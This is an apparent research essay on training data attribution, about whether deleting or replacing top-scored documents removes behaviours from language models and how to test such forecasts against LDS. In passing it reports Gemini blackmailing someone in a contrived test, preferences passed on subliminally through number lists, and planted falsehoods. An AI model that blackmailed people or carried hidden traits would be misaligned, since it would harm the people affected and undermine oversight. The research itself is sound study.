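Rosser and Lee tested the persona explanation by fine-tuning the model from before mid-training. This model needed four times as much training to become a coherent assistant, and then showed mostly the same behaviours. Deleting the top-scored documents worked somewhat better on this model, especially when 10% were removed to reduce how often it validated feelings. Training on one kind of data reproduced the behaviours less fully. The persona explanation predicts both changes. But the models that showed less of a behaviour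 were often worse assistants overall, so part of the improvement may not be specific to the deleted documents.

Some evidence also supports the other explanation, that faint signals are spread over the data. In subliminal learning, a model picks up a preference from apparently unrelated data. For example, it can become fond of dogs after training on lists of numbers written by a model that prefers dogs. Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026), in *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, scored such lists and trained models on the top and bottom tenths. With OLMo-3-7B, the two tenths had indistinguishable effects for two of three animals under every scoring method used.

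Scoring individual tokens worked better than scoring whole documents. On Qwen2.5-3B, the top 10% of tokens alone transmitted the preference for dogs as strongly as the whole dataset. Weckbecker and colleagues suggest that the signal is in a few tokens scattered across many documents, so averaging the scores within each document dilutes it. A behaviour can therefore have a small, identifiable source that removing whole documents cannot isolate.

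### Deleting and replacing

A related experiment separates the effect of removing documents from the effect of changing their content. In June 2026, Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* examined three undesirable traits of Gemini: expressing negative emotion when repeatedly told it is wrong, doubting that the year is 2026, and blackmailing someone in a highly contrived test scenario. The researchers fine-tuned the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from OLMo's data. Date confusion and blackmail appeared when a Gemini model had written the answers, but not when the answers were the ones already in OLMo's data. Training on these prompts reduced negative emotion whichever model had written the answers, and the researchers did not pursue that trait further.

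They then looked for the prompts responsible for the other two traits. For date confusion, these were the 734 prompts for which an answer mentioned a date. For blackmail, they were the 540 prompts for which an answer involved role-play. Replacing Gemini's answers to these prompts with OLMo's removed the corresponding trait, but deleting the prompts had almost no effect.

Google DeepMind suggests that after the removal, related behaviour in the remaining answers still teaches the model the trait. Replacing an answer instead gives the model a different example to follow in the situation where the trait would appear. The researchers leave open whether the remaining answers work through a persona or contain milder versions of the trait. They argue that attribution is well suited to behaviours that depend on a few documents, and poorly suited to behaviours that any large enough subset of the data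 produces.

Replacement also beat deletion in preference training, where a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), which describes the method that Rosser and Lee adapted for their activation scores, traced a tendency of OLMo 2 to comply with harmful requests to particular pairs. Deleting these pairs reduced the behaviour by 63%, while swapping their "better" and "worse" labels reduced it by 78%. Ai2, the institute that develops OLMo, describes a similar case in which the preferred answer complied with a harmful request and the rejected one discouraged it. These results fit Rosser and Lee's finding that refusal is unusually easy to trace. Each such pair explicitly teaches the model something about refusing, which coding problems don't do.

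### Would a high LDS have helped?

Rosser and Lee did not measure LDS, so their experiment doesn't directly show that a method with a high LDS can fail at deliberate removal. They also used the scores only to rank documents and never compared predicted changes in behaviour with actual ones, so a method that correctly predicted that a deletion would have no effect would still have failed their test.

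A made-up example shows how attribution can be good while filtering by it is useless. Suppose every document pushes the model towards an assistant persona, and the top-scored tenth push twice as hard as the rest. Let P be the sum of these pushes, equal to 5 for the full data, and suppose the behaviour appears in a share 1 − e^(−P) of answers.

| Documents removed | Total push | Answers with the behaviour |
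|---|---|---|
| None | 5.00 | 99.3% |
| Random 10% | 4.50 | 98.9% |
| Top 10% | 4.09 | 98.3% |

Without training noise, a method that measured every document's push exactly would have an LDS of 1, because more total push always means more of the behaviour. The top 10% of documents by its scores would be the most influential ones, but deleting them would have almost no visible effect. Telling that deletion apart from a random one would take thousands of test answers.

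The studies that measured both LDS and removal used easier outputs. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (Heo, Rosser and Kim, 2026) compared ways of compressing influence calculations for GPT-2. Its method beat the other compression methods on LDS, and deleting the examples it ranked highest also raised the model's perplexity most. On the same model, Li and colleagues found that LDS closely tracked their lower-compute test, which uses one extra training step. The main exception was representation similarity, which doesn't use gradients. So LDS helps identify methods that find influential text, at least when the output is how well a small model predicts words.

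The evidence for larger models is less direct. Heo and colleagues could not feasibly retrain OLMo 2 models with up to 32 billion parameters, so they measured how closely each compressed method reproduced EK-FAC's rankings. They justified this by showing that two measures of agreement with EK-FAC correlated with LDS on GPT-2, with rank correlations of 0.84 and 0.95. Yet in Rosser and Lee's control, EK-FAC barely beat random deletion, while deleting the documents chosen by a judge that had no information about the model's training removed the misalignment completely. The models, data and outputs all differ, so this doesn't refute the use of EK-FAC as a reference, but it does make close agreement with EK-FAC weak evidence that a method can identify which documents to delete to remove a behaviour.

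It is also uncertain how far Rosser and Lee's result extends, because they used one model, an adapter instead of full fine-tuning, and a hundredth of the data. Their fine-tuned model gave a usable assistant answer only 49% of the time, compared with 98% for the official version, so some of the measured behaviours may have been weak or unstable to begin with.

Whether a filter beats random deletion can also depend on the model. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) deleted 244 of 1,000 fine-tuning examples, chosen either by a forecast of their harm or at random. Deleting by forecast worked better than random deletion on Qwen3.5-4B and Nemotron-3-Super, but worse on GPT-4.1. On Qwen3.5-4B, random deletion raised the rate of misaligned answers from 2% to 4%. Ordinary conversations contain little misalignment to remove, and at such low rates, chance differences in the random draw or the training run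 could make a filter look much better or worse than it is.

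## What test would show that a method can predict a targeted removal?

A convincing test would use a method to predict how much removing a topic will change an ability, then compare that prediction with the change measured in models retrained without the topic. Three earlier studies each contain part of such a test, but none contains all three parts. Murata and colleagues removed whole image classes, Rosser and Lee compared each deletion with a random one of the same size, and Heidari and colleagues measured how far predictions were from the true effects of joint removals.

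### A design

1. Choose 20 topics of equal size and fix the list of documents on each, before computing any scores.
2. Train five models on the full corpus with different seeds, and compute attribution scores from them.
3. Record a numerical forecast for every planned removal.
4. For each topic, retrain without 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of its documents, using the same five seeds.
5. At each of the four levels, retrain without an equal amount of randomly chosen text.
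6. Test every model on all 20 topics and on general abilities.
7. Compare the forecasts with the measured changes.

Fixing the topics before seeing the scores keeps the scores from influencing which documents are removed. Otherwise the test would measure how well a method picks documents, as top-k deletion does. An experimenter who had seen the scores might also define a topic in a way that favours the method. The topics should differ in redundancy, with some found only in a few specialised sources and others also covered by the rest of the corpus, because a method may predict only one kind of removal well. They should contain equal numbers of tokens, so that a method can't do well just by counting documents.

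The partial removals show where a forecast starts to fail. In the constructed example about a chemical reaction, with 1,000 topic documents and 10 outside ones, the figures are:

| Share of topic removed | True drop | Forecast from random halves | Forecast from influence function |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.28 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 50% | 0.68 | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| 75% | 1.36 | 1.49 | 0.74 |
| 100% | 4.62 | 1.98 | 0.99 |

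The forecast from random halves is only 9% too high at 75% removal, but less than half the true drop at 100%. A benchmark that stopped at 75% would make this method look accurate because it would miss the method's worst error.

The protocol also has to state its refill policy, meaning whether the training run gets shorter after the removal or repeats some of the remaining text. Both versions are worth running if the budget allows, and each needs its own random controls and forecasts.

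Pairing the runs reduces noise. In a small experiment on 1,024 passages, Li and colleagues deleted 50 randomly chosen passages one at a time and trained GPT-2-small with 50 seeds for each deletion. Including 50 runs on the full set, this took 2,550 runs. For a given seed, every run had the same starting parameters and the same batches in the same order, except that one batch was a passage short. Differences between paired runs therefore came from the missing passage and not from a reshuffled corpus. Topic removals with shortened training can use the same pairing, but refilling changes the batches.

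### Choosing what to measure

A developer who removes a topic wants to know how the removal affects whole capabilities, so the test should cover these as well as single queries. For chemistry, it could include the average log-probability of the correct answers on a chemistry exam. The test should also report accuracy because most users care about it, even though accuracy can change abruptly when log-probabilities change smoothly.

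Testing every model on all 20 topics requires no extra training. At each level, it gives a grid of 400 effects, and 20 of these are losses on the removed topic. The other 380 are effects on abilities that should survive the removal. General tests, such as arithmetic or reading comprehension, also measure abilities that should survive.

The 20 losses that topics suffer from their own removal need a separate analysis from the other 380 effects. Keyword search would correctly predict that removing chemistry harms chemistry most, and could get a high correlation over the whole grid without any information about how the model learned. It is harder to forecast which topics lose most from their own removal, and which removals damage other subjects. Keyword search and text similarity therefore make good baselines, once the experimenter has used a few spare topics to convert their scores into the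 units of the output.

### Scoring the forecasts

Let Δₜ be the measured change after removing topic t, averaged over seeds, and Δ̂ₜ the forecast. The typical error in size is:

$$\text{RMSE}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{20}\sum_{t=1}^{20}\big(\hat\Delta_t-\Delta_t\big)^2}$$

To be useful, a method has to beat the forecast that every topic will lose the same amount. Seed noise inflates the squared error, but one can estimate the noise from how much the seeds disagree and subtract it, much as Vary and colleagues do for LDS.

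The calibration slope is b in the best-fitting line Δₜ = a + bΔ̂ₜ. For perfect forecasts, b is 1 and a is 0. If a method forecasts losses of 1, 2 and 3 and the true losses are 5, 10 and 15, its rank correlation is 1 but its slope is 5. Multiplying its forecasts by five would fix them, provided the slope is the same for other topics. Estimating the slope on ten topics and checking it on the other ten would test this. Forecasts with a slope near 1 can still be inaccurate, because large errors in opposite directions can cancel out.

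The test should also report how often the forecast has the right sign, leaving out effects too small to distinguish from noise. A wrong sign matters most for abilities that survive the removal, where a developer might expect an improvement and get a loss. Rank correlation is still useful for deciding which of several topics would do the least damage if removed.

The same analysis applies to the difference between a topic removal and its random control. This difference excludes the general harm from having less data, so analyzing it shows whether a method can predict the effects specific to removing that topic.

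### The budget

| Purpose | Calculation | Training runs |
|---|---|---|
| Topic removals | 20 topics × 4 levels × 5 seeds | 400 |
| Random controls | 4 levels × 5 seeds | 20 |
| Full corpus | 5 seeds | 5 |
| Total | | 425 |
| Standard LDS evaluation | 100 subsets × 5 seeds | 500 |

Twenty random controls are enough because the topics are equal in size and can share one set. Running everything under a second refill policy would add 420 runs. Repeating only the complete removals and their controls would add 105, bringing the total to 530.

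The compute needed for a run depends mainly on the model. Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned adapters on about 10,000 conversations for *DATE-LM*, a benchmark of attribution methods for language models. This took about 4 GPU-hours for a model with one billion parameters and 24 for one with eight billion. At those rates, 425 runs on ten GPUs would take about one week for the smaller model and six weeks for the larger. But fine-tuning experiments can't show what happens when a topic is missing from pretraining. Testing that requires hundreds of pretraining runs, which are feasible only with even smaller models and not at the scale of a frontier model.

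Twenty topics give only a coarse estimate of the rank correlation. If the measured value is 0.5, the true value could plausibly be from about 0.05 to 0.8. The four levels add little precision because they are repeated measurements of the same topics. Using the 400 runs on 80 topics, each removed completely, would narrow the range to about 0.3 to 0.65 but would not measure the shape of the curve. I would keep the four levels for a first test, because the size and shape of the errors are more informative than a precise rank correlation.

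Results from small models need a separate check before anyone applies them to large ones. Jiao and colleagues measured how well methods detect harmful training examples, on a scale where 1 is perfect. On a Llama model with one billion parameters, similarity of internal representations scored 0.76 and LESS, a gradient-based method, scored 0.70. On one with eight billion, the similarity method's score rose to 0.99 and LESS's fell to 0.63. A modest check on a larger model could use ten training runs, with two seeds for each of three completely removed topics, two random controls and two runs on the full data. The topics should include one whose removal the method predicted badly at small scale, to see whether the error grows, shrinks or changes sign.

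### What existing tests cover

| Test | What changes in the training data | Measures the size of forecast errors? |
|---|---|---|
| LDS | A random share of every topic goes | No |
| Random inclusion of groups | A random selection of whole groups goes | Yes |
| Joint removal | All groups that teach one thing go | Yes |
| Application tasks with deletion | The 10 or 30 top-scored examples go | No |
| Tail-patch score | The model trains further on top-scored examples | No |

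Sampling whole groups is the simplest improvement on LDS. If each of 20 topics has an even chance of being in a training subset, each topic is entirely absent from about half the runs. Heidari and colleagues used this design with up to 24 groups. But a typical run lacks about ten of the 20 topics, so the runs measure what a topic adds to a corpus that is already missing many others. Keeping each group with 90% probability stays closer to the full corpus. In 100 such runs, a given group is absent about ten times and a given pair about once, but there is only about a 10% chance that any run lacks a given set of three. So if chemistry is split into separate groups for textbooks, papers and forums, probably no run will remove all of it.

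The joint-removal error that Heidari and colleagues used for nonlinear datamodels closes this gap and is the closest existing measure to the one proposed here. However, they built the tasks and knew which groups taught what, while a real topic has uncertain boundaries and unlabelled substitutes. Their results also suggest that a method's success at one use may not carry over to another. On the 12-group task, the tensor train was much better than its rivals at finding groups that were useful together, but two rivals did as well at choosing a complete training set.

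*DATE-LM* instead tests attribution on three practical tasks: choosing training data, finding harmful examples and tracing facts. Jiao and colleagues avoided LDS because it needs hundreds of retraining runs and doesn't directly measure how useful a method is. Unlike most LDS evaluations, their benchmark includes strong baselines that don't estimate influence. In selecting pretraining data, for instance, a classifier that rates the educational value of web pages led to slightly better models than gradient similarity did.

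For the harmful examples, they deleted the 30 training examples that each method scored highest and retrained the model. The three datasets contained 66, 70 and 97 harmful examples, so more than half remained even if every deletion was correct. Detection and retraining results could disagree sharply. On one dataset, representation similarity detected harmful examples almost perfectly (0.98) with the eight-billion-parameter model, but deleting its choices raised the share of answers with the worst safety rating from 60% to 74%. LESS detected harmful examples less well (0.77), yet deleting its choices lowered that share to 55%. These figures are averaged over repeated answers but not over training seeds, so some of the gap may be due to chance.

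The task on facts used planted falsehoods, such as replacing "Microsoft" with "Google" in half of the statements whose answer was "Microsoft". The test included only questions that the model had consistently answered with the falsehood. Deleting ten top-scored examples per entity and retraining cut the rate of false answers to 1% with gradient similarity and 27% with keyword search. This is good evidence that gradient similarity found more of the important examples, but weaker evidence about the size of the effect, because there was no random deletion for comparison. Questions selected because the model consistently answered them falsely will usually get fewer false answers after retraining, whichever examples are deleted.

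For models too large to retrain, Li and colleagues used the tail-patch score, which is the rise in the query text's probability after one extra training step. They took this step on the 8 top-scored examples for a model with 7 billion parameters and on 48 for one with 70 billion, and tuned the learning rate by hand. The score tracked LDS on GPT-2-small, but the largest model is more than 500 times that size. If the score tracks LDS as closely for larger models, methods with similar LDS will also get similar tail-patch scores, so it won't reveal differences that LDS misses. If it doesn't, there is little reason to treat the score as a substitute for retraining.

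More basically, one more training step on a document shows what the model can still gain from it, rather than what the model would lose if the document were removed. A model trained on a thousand documents that state a fact may gain almost nothing from another copy, even though it would lose the fact if all thousand were removed.

Researchers on image generators have given the clearest reasons for not using LDS. *Attributing HOW, Not Just WHICH*, from October 2026, examines which training images support one factor, such as the style of a generated picture. Much like *Concept-TRAK*, it argues that a random removal leaves many examples of a common factor in place. It adds that a linear response per example can then understate the importance of the images that carry the factor, and it also cites the resources needed to train many text-to-image models. It still considers LDS appropriate for questions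 about a single numerical output, and describes retraining on subsets as a useful complement to its own test.

That test checks whether a method retrieves images with the requested style. With only two styles, all five methods put a correct image first at least 97% of the time, so the test hardly separated them. Retrieval can also reward visual resemblance. In *Concept-TRAK*, the DAS method found images with the right facial attribute 96% of the time for combinations of attributes that appeared in the training data, but only 67% of the time for one that did not.

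*Attributing HOW, Not Just WHICH* also contains half of a targeted-removal test. It deleted every image in one of two equally common styles, retrained, and compared the result with a random deletion of the same size. If L is the average error in removing noise from held-out images, the effect specific to the style is:

$$\big[L_{\text{style removed}}-L_{\text{random}}\big]_{\text{that style}}-\big[L_{\text{style removed}}-L_{\text{random}}\big]_{\text{other style}}$$

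This was positive for both styles, at 0.00127 for ukiyo-e prints and 0.00146 for post-impressionist paintings. The experiment has a complete removal, a matched control and a category that the removal was meant to leave intact, so the only thing missing is a forecast to compare with the result.

### Reasons to keep LDS

The main advantage of LDS over retrieval is that it tests causal effects, by comparing scores with what happens when the training data change. In a second experiment on facts, with Llama 3.1 8B, Jiao and colleagues found that keyword search put 87% of the supporting examples in its top 50, while LESS put only 4% there. Yet deleting the top ten examples chosen by LESS and retraining left the model correct on 29% of questions, compared with 39% for keyword search. A retrieval test would have ranked keyword search higher, even though deleting the examples it chose had less effect.

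LDS also works for any output that can be expressed as a number, and the same retrained models can be used to test every method. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* classes it as "application-agnostic" because it needs no labels for harmful text, facts or styles. Even *Attributing HOW, Not Just WHICH* used LDS on 64 random halves to choose among 27 settings for a rival method.

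Finally, LDS filters out methods that fail even on subsets with nearly the same composition as the full dataset. Deng, Li and colleagues (2024) compared nine methods in *dattri*, a software library for attribution. On neural networks, three of them did about as well on LDS as random scores would. Two of those three still beat chance at finding mislabelled examples, so an application test alone would not have ruled them out. Leave-one-out correlation, which uses the effects of removing single examples, could not distinguish the methods because all nine were close to random on it. If an additive method can't order random subsets, there is little reason to use 425 runs to test it on topics.

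The filter shouldn't apply to nonlinear datamodels, however, because LDS doesn't test their direct forecasts. They should go straight to the targeted test.

The two tests can share much of their computation. Vary and colleagues have published their retraining results, so anyone can compute LDS on the datasets they used without training the subset models again. Running the targeted test with the same models and data would show whether methods with a higher LDS also better predict the effect of removing a whole topic.
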